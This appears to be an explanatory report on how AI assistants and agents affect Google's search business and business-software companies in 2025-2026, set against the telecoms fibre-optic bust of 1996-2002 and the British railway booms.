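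*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), which draws on OpenAI's own data, reports that 700 million users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Roughly 24 percent of the messages sought information, and 2 percent concerned products to buy. That is about 600 million requests for information a day, compared with nearly 14 billion Google searches. Messages about products came to about 50 million a day, equal to around 2 percent of Google's perhaps 2.7 billion daily commercial searches.

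Those figures are rough and more than a year old. A conversation that replaces a single search can contain several messages, so the count overstates ChatGPT's size. But a further 29 percent of messages asked for practical guidance, such as tutoring or how-to advice, which many people used to get through Google. ChatGPT has grown since, and OpenAI began testing ads in it in early 2026, so it now competes for advertising budgets as well as for questions.

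In the third quarter of 2026, Google seems to have been cannibalising its own search business more than losing users. Its query growth sped up, when it should have slowed if people were leaving in large numbers. Alphabet says commercial queries grew as well. But it ranks the growth against earlier years without giving a figure, and it does not say how it counts a conversation with several follow-up questions. If each follow-up counts as a query, the total can rise quickly even if people aren't using Google for many more things. Google could also be gaining low-value queries while losing a smaller number of valuable ones, and the total would not show it.

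Investors worry most about shopping agents, which do not need ads. Nick Jones, an analyst at BNP Paribas, said the results probably revived fears about Meta's Muse agent as well as ChatGPT, according to MarketWatch. Google is responding by building agents itself. NetEase reports that Google is developing common standards for agents to shop and pay, and a shopping cart that works across its services. Google does not yet report revenue from these projects separately.

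### The antitrust ruling of September 2025

Google's hold on search also rests on being the default search engine in browsers and on phones. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had kept an illegal monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made it the default. The Department of Justice asked him to force the sale of Chrome and to ban payments for default placement, but he refused both requests on 2 September 2025.

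AI was central to Mehta's reasons. He wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, since no witness at the first trial had described it as a near-term threat to Google, while at the second it came up constantly. He thought chatbot makers were in a "better position, both financially and technologically, to compete with Google" than any traditional search company, except perhaps Microsoft, had been for decades, though he did not find that chatbots had already replaced search engines. He therefore preferred to give that competition room to work, and he admitted that predicting the future was not a judge's strength.

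Mehta also tried to stop Google from carrying its advantage in search into the market for AI assistants. The ban on exclusive contracts covers the Gemini chatbot as well as search and Chrome, so Google cannot pay a phone maker to shut out rival assistants. Google must also share some of its search index and user behaviour data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, had testified that Google turned down OpenAI's request to use its search results, and that OpenAI was still years away from answering most queries with its own search technology. In December 2025 Mehta limited default contracts to one year. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

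Alphabet's shares rose by about 9 percent the day after the September ruling. Google had kept the right to pay for the most valuable search placements, partly because the judge believed AI companies could compete even if Google kept it. Unlike Netscape, ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users while Google was still the default search engine on nearly every phone, which suggests that defaults protect a search engine much less against a product people seek out by name.

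### Could Google respond without destroying itself?

Ferguson published his doubts in June 2025, a month after Google opened AI Mode to all American users. Over the next five quarters, Google showed AI answers to billions of people, and its search revenue grew 12 to 19 percent year over year in each quarter. Google's results so far contradict the strong version of his claim, that any effective response would wreck the old business.

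The narrower version has more support. Google has built a heavily used product that gives direct answers and earns less per query than the one it partly replaces. Google promotes it anyway, which makes sense if the alternative is to lose those users. Dan Davies's monopolist makes the same choice when it accepts 90 to avoid 50. Google is still growing, though, and has not yet had to accept anything worse than slower growth.

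Pichai compares the change with the arrival of smartphones, when Google also improved the product first and worried about revenue later. That precedent is encouraging for Alphabet because the company's revenue grew strongly even though ads on phones were worth less than ads on computers. Google's average price per click fell by 12 percent in 2012 and 8 percent in 2013, but paid clicks rose by 34 and 25 percent.

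In 2026, by contrast, the price per click is rising and clicks have slowed. Phones gave people many more occasions to click on an ad, whereas in AI Mode they ask longer questions and, so far, have fewer ads to click on. Google is now adding ads to AI Mode in more countries and testing them in longer conversations in the United States. If clicks start to keep up with queries again, the third quarter of 2026 will look like a difficult stage in another successful transition. If Google fills AI Mode with ads and clicks still lag, people may prefer to get answers without ads, and by then they will have several other places to ask.

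## Business software companies and the share-price falls of 2026

Google's users pay nothing, so an AI rival can reduce its revenue only by changing what advertisers spend. Companies that sell software to businesses charge their customers directly, and most use per-seat pricing, a monthly or yearly fee for each user. Salesforce, one of the largest, stores the records that sales and customer-service staff work from. It runs its software in data centres, so customers need only a browser, an arrangement called software as a service (SaaS).

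If an AI agent did the work of ten employees who use a software product, the customer might stop paying for their seats. Investors became alarmed by this possibility in early 2026, long before it appeared in any large supplier's accounts.

### From Claude Cowork to the November falls

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, on 12 January 2026. The user gives it access to a folder and describes a task, such as turning a pile of receipts into an expense report, and Cowork opens, edits and creates the files. On 30 January Anthropic added plugins, ready-made sets of instructions for jobs including legal work, sales and marketing.

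On 3 February software and related shares lost about $285 billion of market value. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell by about 16 percent. StockStory's *Workday, Oracle, and Palantir Technologies Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026) attributes the falls to the launch of Cowork, but Cowork had been out for three weeks by then and its plugins for two trading days. Herbert (2026), in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, also links the faster selling to the new legal, sales and marketing tools. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, puts the first-quarter fall in the S&P index of software and services companies at about 25 percent. Most of the fall, which commentators called the "SaaSpocalypse", came before the end of February.

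Software shares made up the losses in the second half of the year, though they remained sensitive to news about Anthropic. They fell on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, but a US military helicopter also went down near Oman that day. CFi.CN's *Anthropic二季收入超115亿 软件股集体大幅回调* (2026) describes another fall in August, after Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. Some investors timed their sales badly. *Investors Pulled $700 Million From IGV Hours Before Snowflake Reignited Software* (Ehsan, 2026) describes how they took $700 million out of the leading software fund in a single session, just before the data company Snowflake published strong results.

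The falls in November had several causes. On 5 November, after the US midterm elections, Palantir fell 10 percent and the security company CrowdStrike 9 percent. Moadel (2026), in *Palantir Tumbles 10%, CrowdStrike Sinks 9%*, points out that the year's winners fell furthest while the laggards barely moved, the reverse of what fear of AI agents would produce. On 17 November Salesforce fell 9.5 percent, the software company ServiceNow 6.5 percent and the software fund 3.3 percent. Baystreet.ca's *What Software Stocks Like CRM, INTU, and NOW Plunged* attributes this to Anthropic's coming share sale and the coding tools it sells. Three days later the Nasdaq index fell 5.28 percent and lost all its gains for the year, according to AFP's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). The slump hit chip makers hardest, and Herbert reports that software held up fairly well.

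By late November, software companies' share prices had diverged widely. CrowdStrike was up 72 percent for the year and its rival Palo Alto Networks 89 percent, because investors expected AI to make hacking easier and security more necessary. Salesforce and Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, were down more than 30 percent. Intuit, which sells tax and bookkeeping software to households and small firms, was down 58 percent.

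### Fewer seats when agents do the work

Suppose a company employs 100 people to answer customers' questions and pays its software supplier $150 a month for each, or $15,000 in total. AI agents then take over 5,000 of the 10,000 monthly conversations, and the company needs only 50 people. The supplier's seat revenue falls to $7,500 a month.

The supplier can charge for the agents' work instead. Salesforce launched its own AI agents in 2024 at $2 a conversation, and at that price the 5,000 conversations would bring in $10,000. Total revenue would rise by 17 percent, to $17,500.

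Profit would not rise with revenue, because every conversation uses computing power. *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆* (Liu, 2026) cites advice from the Boston Consulting Group that software companies should at first accept gross margins of 50 to 60 percent on new AI products. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. The consultants think that some products built on the leading models may never reach the 80 to 90 percent usual for software. If the supplier in the example keeps 85 percent of its seat revenue and 55 percent of its agent revenue, its gross profit falls by 7 percent, from $12,750 to $11,875, even though its revenue grows.

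The customer saves the wages of 50 people, far more than its whole software bill, so it could afford to pay more than $2. Whether the supplier can charge more depends on competition. If the customer uses an agent from Anthropic, OpenAI or a start-up, the supplier loses half its seats and gains nothing.

Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises technology buyers and sellers, uses the term "agentic arbitrage" for agents that work across several programs so that employees rarely need to open them. It estimates that this exposes up to $234 billion of spending on business applications by 2030, about 20 percent of the total for software sold as a service. Gartner expects incumbents to keep some of this spending by selling their own agents, which would cannibalise their existing products, and new companies to take the rest. George Brocklehurst, who leads this research, called the change "less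 an apocalypse and more of a metamorphosis", but he also described an existential threat to suppliers that keep defending per-user licences and dashboards.

### Customers who write their own software

The other fear was that companies would use AI coding tools to build the software they had been buying. Klotz thinks this fear is exaggerated for most kinds of business software, mainly because running, repairing and changing a program costs more than writing it. By a common rule of thumb, that work accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the total cost.

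Suppose a program would cost a company 100 over its lifetime, 30 to write and 70 to maintain. If AI cuts the writing cost by 90 percent and the maintenance cost by 20 percent, the total falls to 59. Building and maintaining the program is then cheaper than a subscription that costs 70 over the same period, but not one that costs 40. Suppliers can often charge the lower price because they spread their costs over thousands of customers and can use the same coding tools.

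Suppliers also provide things that new code doesn't replace. Salesforce, for example, stores a company's customer records in a form that dozens of other programs expect, along with rules about which employees may see what. An AI agent that changes an order still has to record the change somewhere and follow those rules. Moving everything to a new system takes months and risks errors in day-to-day operations. In 2025 Salesforce also used its control of data to limit how outside AI programs could copy and store messages from Slack, its workplace chat service.

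Software suppliers to regulated industries have spent years obtaining the necessary certificates. A European bank that writes its own software must show that it meets the EU's rules on digital resilience, and it bears the consequences if the software fails, because the makers of AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for the code. Klotz concludes that companies have most reason to build simple utilities and the custom programs that set them apart from competitors, and least reason to replace the systems that hold their official records. His analysis rests on economic theory and earlier research, because few companies had used the new tools long enough to be studied.

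Software for one person's tasks should therefore be in danger before software that a whole company shares. Someone who needs to merge PDF files can check at a glance whether a homemade tool works, and nobody else depends on it. Share prices fit this only partly. Intuit's customers are mostly individuals and small firms, and its shares fell most, but shares in Salesforce, which sells a shared record system, fell about as much as Adobe's.

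### What customers have done so far

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gathers public data on each step between cheaper coding and lost sales: what AI agents can do, how much software people are making, how much of it competes with paid products, and whether customers are switching.

The study found rapid growth in the early steps of displacement. The researchers chose 12 commercial products, including Photoshop, Grammarly and the project-planning tool Trello, before looking for substitutes. A broad search found 575 free, open-source projects that seemed to do the same core job as one of these products. A third of them were created after the first AI coding agents arrived in February 2025. The total of 575 is an upper limit, because the search relied partly on keywords. Only 45 projects met a stricter rule that required them to name the product they replaced.

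In 12 days of public work, the developers of the ArtCraft project and their AI agents produced 12 applications for its Craft suite, including substitutes for Photoshop, Word and Excel. The code ran to 2.6 million lines, but the developers' own plans described the typical application as about half ready for real work. The suite's imitation of Adobe's software worried investors in November.

Companies' software purchases had barely changed. Software that American companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0 percent of all software investment in 2022 to 13.3 percent in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent. But those figures end before Cowork appeared. The official statistics also value in-house software by what companies pay their programmers, so if the same programmers wrote twice as much with AI, the figures would not change.

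Survey evidence is more mixed. In a McKinsey survey of May and June 2026, which drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because its own staff could make what they needed with coding agents. In a separate survey of programmers, only 18.6 percent of the 13,338 people who described the purpose of software they had built in-house said they were replacing a paid supplier. The percentages don't conflict, because the two groups answered different questions. A company can skip a new product and keep all its old ones, in which case the supplier would see slower growth but no cancellations.

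Malo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking a particular customer's homemade tool to a purchase that the customer reduced or cancelled, so they cannot say how often customers replace paid software or how much money suppliers have lost. They propose new surveys in 2028 to check whether the 18.6 percent has risen. If the threat is real, they say, vulnerable suppliers should show pressure on seats, prices or revenue by 2031. They call the near-total disappearance of paid applications by 2036 an extreme hypothesis and do not forecast it.

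### The results of 2 December 2026

Three software companies published results on the same evening.

| | Salesforce | Snowflake | C3.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main product | Customer records and sales software | Storage and analysis of company data | Ready-made AI applications for companies |
| Mostly charges by | Seat | Use | Use |
| Quarterly revenue | $11.6 billion | $1.74 billion | $53 million |
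| Growth on a year earlier | 13% | 43% | –29% |
| Largest share-price move that evening | down over 10% | up over 10% | down over 18% |

Buying Informatica, a data-management company, raised Salesforce's reported revenue growth. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) notes that Informatica contributed $470 million. Without it, revenue would have grown by about 9 percent. Salesforce (2025) had reported 9 percent growth for the same quarter a year earlier, before it owned Informatica, so the year of the "SaaSpocalypse" made no visible difference to its growth.

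Salesforce's free cash flow fell by 33 percent to $1.5 billion, although a single quarter's cash depends heavily on when customers pay. Its backlog, the contracted revenue that it has not yet earned, was $65.3 billion according to Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026). The backlog grew by 10 percent over the year with Informatica included, compared with 12 percent the year before without it. New commitments therefore seem to have slowed a little, even though revenue has not. Salesforce also forecast slightly less revenue for the next quarter than analysts expected.

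Snowflake charges for the computing and storage that customers use, so it earns more when an AI agent searches a company's data a thousand times than when an employee searches it once. Revenue from its main product grew 45 percent, compared with 29 percent a year earlier, and the growth rate had risen for four quarters in a row. Existing customers were spending 29 percent more than a year before. AI work is less profitable, and the product's gross margin fell from 76 to 72.6 percent, but its gross profit still rose by almost 40 percent.

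Charging by use does not by itself keep a software company's revenue from falling. C3.ai moved from subscriptions to charging by use in 2022, and its revenue had already fallen by about 20 percent in the year before this latest drop. It sold finished AI applications, which customers can now try to build with general coding tools, and it has folded its older products into a tool for building such applications. It also withdrew its forecast for the year. Snowflake's advantage comes partly from holding the data that every agent needs, whoever makes the agent.

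Salesforce is trying to earn money both from its own software agents and from access to its tools through ChatGPT. Its agents completed 7.2 billion units of work in the quarter. It is also connecting its sales tools to ChatGPT, where it may charge by use. That could bring in revenue from people who no longer open Salesforce, but OpenAI would control the interface they use, as Google and Apple do on phones.

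### Microsoft Office and Copilot

Word and Excel are designed for individual users' tasks, so they should be among the first products to lose business to AI. Anthropic launched its own spreadsheet, whiteboard and dashboard tools in November, and International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets to Rival Excel* (2026) reports that Microsoft's shares fell by about 2 percent.

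Businesses rarely buy Excel by itself. They subscribe to Microsoft 365, which also includes email, shared storage and the accounts employees use to sign in. A company that moved its spreadsheets to Claude would still need the rest and might save very little. Freelancers and households depend less on the shared parts and can leave more easily. The decades of old files that Ferguson mentions make it harder for both groups to leave Excel, although an AI agent that converted them reliably would make it easier.

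Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for these programs, cost businesses $30 a month per person on top of the normal subscription. Microsoft said in January 2026 that customers had 15 million paid Copilot seats, about 3 percent of its more than 450 million business seats. If a company pays $40 a month for each of 100 employees and then cuts 20 jobs because agents do the work, Microsoft loses $800 a month. To make that up, it has to sell Copilot to 27 of the remaining 80 people, or about a third. The share of seats with Copilot was far below that in January, though it has probably risen since.

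In March 2026 Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, which it built with Anthropic's help. Microsoft can offer customers, within their existing subscriptions, much the same kind of agent that frightened investors. This is the strategy DeLong expects from rich incumbents, except that Microsoft relies on a challenger's technology.

Microsoft also earns money by renting computing power to software companies and AI labs through its cloud service, Azure. Snowflake recently committed to spending billions of dollars there over about five years. Salesforce and Adobe have no such business, so AI agents that reduced the number of office workers would hurt them more than Microsoft.

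### Software companies' debts

Lenders have long liked software companies because subscriptions provide steady income. Private-equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money, bought many software companies around 2021. Much of the money came from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies in place of banks. Shares in Blue Owl, Ares and KKR, which manage such funds, fell sharply along with software shares in early February 2026.

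A modest loss of customers is dangerous for a software company with debt. Suppose a company has annual revenue of 300, costs of 200 and interest payments of 60. If it loses 15 percent of its revenue and cannot cut its costs, its operating profit falls from 100 to 55, which no longer covers the interest. Without debt, it would still make a healthy profit. Loans of this kind usually last five to seven years, so companies that borrowed in 2021 must repay or refinance them by about 2028. Lenders who fear AI agents may refuse to refinance, or demand a higher rate, even if a company has kept its customers.

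Salesforce is much stronger and took on debt by choice. In March 2026 it sold $25 billion of bonds to buy back its own shares, which had become cheaper. In the December results, net income fell by 2.5 percent but earnings per share rose by 13 percent, which implies that the number of shares had shrunk by about 14 percent. Interest on the bonds probably explains part of the fall in net income, because the operating margin had risen from 21.3 to 22.8 percent. The buyback was a good deal for the remaining shareholders if investors had been too pessimistic about Salesforce; otherwise the company borrowed to buy shares that were losing value.

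### What the share prices can and cannot show

In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) used an event study to test how investors responded to Anthropic's announcements. An event study compares a share's actual return around a piece of news with the return expected from its past behaviour. The news concerned COBOL, a programming language from around 1960 that many banks still use in their central systems. Anthropic said that Claude could help to modernise COBOL programs, and in late February IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000.

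The study covers 31 companies. Eight, including IBM and Accenture, sell services for old computer systems, and sixteen are banks, insurers and payment firms that use such systems. The other seven are technology companies used as the benchmark. Over three trading days around 24 February, the service companies lost 6.4 percent relative to the benchmark and the financial companies lost 2.6 percent. Gong had expected the service companies to do worse, because cheaper modernisation threatens their fees. But banks also fell, even though cheaper modernisation should have helped them.

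The evidence is also weaker than those averages suggest. After allowing for how often each company's filings mention old technology, the extra loss for service companies was 2.6 percentage points, which is of borderline statistical significance. Most of the service companies' loss came on 23 February, and it shrinks to 0.9 percent when Gong starts measuring on the 24th.

Gong's study cannot measure the "SaaSpocalypse". Its benchmark is Microsoft, Amazon, ServiceNow, Salesforce, Adobe, Intuit and Snowflake, so if all seven fell together, the method would treat the fall as normal. The events it covers also do not include Cowork and its plugins.

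Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used a larger sample to link share prices to actual AI use. They measured use by the 380 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, that passed through the service OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026. Shares that tended to rise when AI use grew faster later returned 0.6 percentage points more per week than shares that tended to fall. The gap was wider around releases of leading models but persisted in other weeks. They suggest that investors may have been revising their views of which companies AI will help or displace, or may have been demanding higher returns for taking on risk. They cannot tell these explanations apart with their data. OpenRouter's users are also mostly developers, and it handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use.

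Several investors now think the panic was a mistake. Herbert quotes a strategist at the bank State Street who thinks the idea that nobody will need software companies is far too simple, and one at the fund manager Man Group who calls 2026 a guessing game in which investors judged too quickly. Barclays' co-head of European equity markets thinks investors have gone from treating the sector as doomed to distinguishing its winners from its losers. MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) similarly reports that investors first thought AI threatened security software and now think AI requires it.

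Investors probably did sell too indiscriminately in February, but neither the fall nor the recovery proves much about displacement. If investors expect a company's profit to grow by 5 percent a year forever and want a 10 percent return, only about a fifth of its value comes from the next five years' profit. They could cut its price by a quarter without expecting any change in its results before 2031, and good results until then would not prove them wrong. Salesforce's shares were 27 percent lower in early December than in January, although its earnings per share had risen. Investors had become less willing to pay for its distant profits, and quarterly reports cannot show whether those profits will arrive. Share prices also cannot show when displacement will happen, which was a weakness of Hobijn and Jovanovic's reading of the 1970s too.

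Individual share prices can show which companies investors worry about most, which is more informative than the movement of an index. A falling share price can also harm the company. Software companies pay many employees partly in shares, so a company whose share price has halved must grant twice as many shares or risk losing its programmers to the AI labs.

Better evidence will come from customers' contracts, but slowly. Salesforce's customers have contracted to pay $33.6 billion over the next 12 months, almost three-quarters of what it expects to earn in the current financial year. If customers on three-year contracts each cut their seats by 15 percent at renewal, the supplier's revenue falls by only 5 percent a year. Customers who signed three-year contracts in late 2025, just before Cowork came out, will not have to decide how many seats they still need until late 2028.

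## The fibre-optic building boom of 1996 to 2002

Companies are building AI data centres before most software customers have decided how many seats they still need. American telecoms companies also built ahead of demand in the late 1990s. Internet traffic grew enormously, as they expected, but most of the companies that laid new long-distance networks lost their investors' money, and two of the largest went bankrupt in 2002.

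### New companies and parallel routes

An optical fibre is a thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. Most of the cost of laying fibre between cities is digging, so companies usually put far more strands in a trench than they need. They leave the spare strands "dark", without the lasers and other equipment needed to carry data.

Before the Telecommunications Act of 1996, long-distance companies competed with each other, but local telephone companies had monopolies. The Act encouraged newcomers by making the local companies connect newcomers' networks to their own and rent out parts of their lines. Powell (2002), who chaired the FCC during the crash, told an investment conference that the government had given the newcomers great advantages and led them to expect protection from failure, however weak their business plans. Powell wanted to rewrite those rules, which gave him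 a reason to stress them, but he also blamed investors, who he thought should have seen that the revenue was not coming.

A telecoms consultant told Gerena, who wrote about the industry for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that in Washington, D.C., each company was laying fibre next to what another had laid the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on trenching. According to figures from the trade association USTelecom in *Broadband Investment Continues Trending Down in 2016* (Brogan, 2017), the yearly capex of American telecoms companies, including spending on mobile and cable networks, more than doubled between 1996 and 2000. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) puts the cost of the new long-distance fibre alone at around $100 billion.

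### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

In 1995 and 1996, when the web first reached a large public, internet traffic doubled every three or four months. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) found in *Growth of the Internet* that by 1997 it was doubling only about once a year, as it had in the early 1990s. They worked at AT&T's research laboratories and had published the same finding in 1998, in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, but the industry went on quoting the 1995–96 rate.

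| Year | Telecoms capex | Estimated US internet traffic (terabytes a month, December) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days since 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $55.3 billion | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | $65.3 billion | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | $72.1 billion | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | $91.8 billion | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | $118.1 billion | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

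By the end of 2000 the popular claim was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. Coffman and Odlyzko did a similar calculation starting from 1994 and found that, for the claim to be true, every American internet user would have had to receive about 5 megabits per second around the clock. Most people at home used modems that ran at about one-ninetieth of that speed.

Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* traces the claim that internet traffic was doubling every few months to a 1996 report from WorldCom, a long-distance company that owned the internet carrier UUNET. *Growth in the "New Economy"* quotes the US Commerce Department repeating the claim in April 1998 and citing UUNET, and Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, writing that data traffic doubled every 90 days in 1999. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers,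 Odlyzko (2010) added that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network. Readers took this as a measure of everyone's traffic, so each new network looked like evidence of demand for another.

Claims about network traffic were hard to check because competing companies kept their figures secret. AT&T had published its figures when it was a monopoly, to persuade regulators to approve its plans. Many people also believed that any new capacity would fill at once. In 1998 the network that serves British universities doubled the capacity of its link to the United States and announced that afternoon use already exceeded 80 of the 90 megabits per second. Coffman and Odlyzko found in the daily records that traffic had risen by less than a third, leaving the link about one-third full on weekdays.

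A builder whose network has room for 100 times current traffic waits less than two years for it to fill if traffic doubles every 100 days, but more than six and a half years if traffic doubles annually. Even annual doubling was extraordinary for a communications business, since American telephone calls had grown by about 5.6 percent a year over the twentieth century.

Traffic was also a poor predictor of revenue. Internet connections earned American companies less than $25 billion in 2000, while the telephone industry as a whole earned about $300 billion. Mobile phones carried less than a tenth as much data as the internet but brought in about twice the revenue, because people paid far more for a call away from home than for the same amount of web data.

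### More capacity from each strand

While companies were digging new trenches, equipment makers were increasing what a single strand of fibre could carry. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many colours of light down the same strand, each with its own stream of data. The first commercial systems appeared in 1996, when a strand on the busiest routes carried 2.5 gigabits per second. By 2002 the carrier Broadwing had a national network that could carry 80 wavelengths of about 10 gigabits per second each on one strand. That was a 320-fold increase in six years, while traffic that doubles every year grows 64-fold in the same time.

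A carrier could therefore meet much of the growth by changing the equipment at the ends of fibre it already owned. Some older fibre could not handle the fastest equipment, so part of the new construction made sense. But every network gained capacity without further digging, including those of companies that had already built too much.

Level 3, which spent more than $10 billion on its network, had expected to cut its prices by about half every year and see demand triple each time, which would have increased its revenue by 50 percent a year. Prices fell faster. Gerena reports that a year's lease on a line between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002. A carrier whose price drops by two-thirds must lease three times as many lines to earn the same amount, but traffic was only doubling. The research firm TeleGeography found a smaller average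 fall on long-distance routes, about 70 percent in two years, according to Light Reading. Mark (2002), in *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*, reports that prices were at or below cost by April 2002.

### How much of the fibre was in use

The press often reported that 95 or 97 percent of the fibre was idle, but Hardy (2002), in *Is too much fiber not enough?*, shows that these figures confused unused capacity with unused fibre. The investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated in March 2001 that American networks used 3 percent of their working capacity on average, but that 35 percent of the fibre was lit, meaning that it had equipment attached. Its next estimate of average use, which also counted backup capacity, was 10.7 percent for 2002. The historical norm was about 15 percent, because carriers build enough capacity for the busiest moments.

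Fibre makers used the same report to predict a shortage that did not come. OFS, one of the largest, reasoned that peak traffic was ten times the average, so networks would soon need 107 percent of their capacity. The president of the industry's trade association warned that some callers would get no dial tone. Merrill thought peaks were only five or six times the average, which implies that working equipment was about 60 percent full at its busiest.

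The manufacturers were right that working capacity was not absurdly large. The surplus lay in fibres and wavelengths that carriers had not yet switched on. TeleGeography estimated that about 10 percent of fibres carried traffic and that those used 10 percent of their wavelengths, according to Laser Focus World, so about 1 percent of potential capacity was in use. Since several companies on the same route could each switch on another wavelength cheaply, competition pushed the price towards the cost of doing so. A price that low contributed nothing towards the cost of digging the trench.

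Customers often could not reach this cheap capacity. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) quotes a Level 3 salesman as saying that running fibre a few hundred feet from the street to a building could cost up to $200,000. Companies had built many lines between cities but too few into the buildings where the traffic began, and most households still had slow telephone connections.

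### Global Crossing and WorldCom

Telecoms capex fell from $118.1 billion in 2000 to $57.0 billion in 2003. By October 2002, according to Powell, the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and a reported $2 trillion of market value, and it owed nearly $1 trillion by some estimates. More than 60 companies had gone bankrupt. The fall in capex also reduced suppliers' revenue. JDS Uniphase, a maker of optical parts whose shares had been worth $181 billion in 2000, wrote off nearly $50 billion and cut its workforce to less than half its peak size.

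Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt. In December 2003 ST Telemedia, a company owned by the Singapore government, bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million. That price valued the whole company at about $600 million, including the $200 million it still owed. Light Reading's *Global Crossing Moves Along* estimates from the company's filings that the network had cost nearly $4 billion, so the sale valued the company at about 15 percent of that cost. The true figure was probably lower, since the company's capital spending in 2000 alone was $4.1 billion, according to Lightwave's *Global Crossing emerges from Chapter 11* (2003). The old shareholders got nothing. Gary Winnick, who had run the company, had sold $735 million of his shares before it collapsed, according to CRN's *Global Crossing Emerging From Bankruptcy*.

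WorldCom, the second-largest long-distance company in the United States, admitted in June 2002 that it had misstated $3.8 billion of expenses, a figure that later grew to about $11 billion. Much of this was rent for other companies' lines, which WorldCom had recorded as capital expenditure to make its profit look higher. In July it missed a $74 million interest payment and filed for bankruptcy, with $107 billion of declared assets and $41 billion of debt, according to CNN/Money (2002).

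WorldCom's fraud hid its trouble for a while and made its collapse more sudden, but prices were falling for honest companies as well. Global Crossing had also inflated its reported sales by swapping capacity with other carriers.

### Who gained from the cheap networks

WorldCom left bankruptcy in April 2004 under the name MCI, with $35 billion less debt. Verizon bought it for $7.6 billion, less than 5 percent of WorldCom's market value in April 1999. Verizon was the successor to some of the local monopolies that the 1996 Act had tried to open to competition. SBC, another successor, bought AT&T in 2005. The newcomers had been right about the internet's importance, but the local incumbents ended up with much of the equipment that carried it.

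Buying cheaply did not guarantee a quick profit. Global Crossing's last report to the bankruptcy court showed a loss of $99 million on revenue of $252 million, even though the company was free of its heavy interest payments (UPI, 2003). It kept losing money for years.

Companies that needed to move a lot of data gained more reliably. Google, which had no part in laying the long-distance cables, began buying unused fibre in the mid-2000s. Cheap capacity also helped YouTube and Netflix offer video over the internet. The fibre was still good when demand arrived because it has a design life of 25 or 30 years. AI chips lose their value much sooner.

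Internet traffic never stopped growing. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025), which measures traffic through the exchange points where networks connect, found growth of 23.4 percent in 2023 and 16.9 percent in 2024. Yet American telecoms companies invested $89.6 billion in 2024, according to USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025). That is about a quarter less than they invested in 2000, and less than half the 2000 level after adjusting for inflation.

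### The British railway boom of the 1840s

Britain had a similar boom in railways in the 1840s. Parliament authorised 805 miles of line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Investment peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, roughly 7 percent of national income and almost as much as the government's whole budget. Odlyzko puts total investment over the boom at between 15 and 20 percent of a year's national income. Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 that her £50 shares in the York and North Midland had once reached £120 and now stood at £20. The main problem was that the new lines cost more than their promoters expected and earned less. But the projects of 1844 to 1846 produced more than 6,000 miles of railway, equal to over half the length of Britain's present network, and much of it is still in use.

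An earlier British railway boom, in the 1830s, shows that such episodes don't always end in disaster. Share prices collapsed in 1837, but building continued, traffic met the promoters' forecasts, and investors who kept their shares earned more than they could have elsewhere. Odlyzko thinks this success encouraged investors in the 1840s to ignore the warnings. A fall in share prices during construction therefore doesn't show whether the builders will lose money.

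### Too many builders, falling costs and debt

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion at 8 percent to build a route. It owes $80 million a year in interest and spends another $20 million a year running the route. It expects to lease 100 lines at $1.5 million a year each, which would bring in $150 million and leave a profit of $50 million.

If three rivals build the same route and the four companies share the customers equally, each leases 25 lines and takes in $37.5 million. That covers the running costs but less than a quarter of the interest. Each of the four plans would have been sound if the company had the route to itself. The railway investors of the 1840s lost money mainly in this way, without any sudden jump in the capacity of a mile of track. Investors can check for this problem by adding up the capacity that all the builders plan and comparing the total with a demand forecast from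 someone who is not building.

Even with no rivals on the route, better equipment on neighbouring routes could cut the price of a line by 90 percent. The company's 100 lines would then bring in $15 million, less than its running costs. Growing demand could make up for the lower price if the volume sold rose by a larger factor than the price fell, but for long-distance fibre it did not. The same test applies to AI models, which are also becoming cheaper to use.

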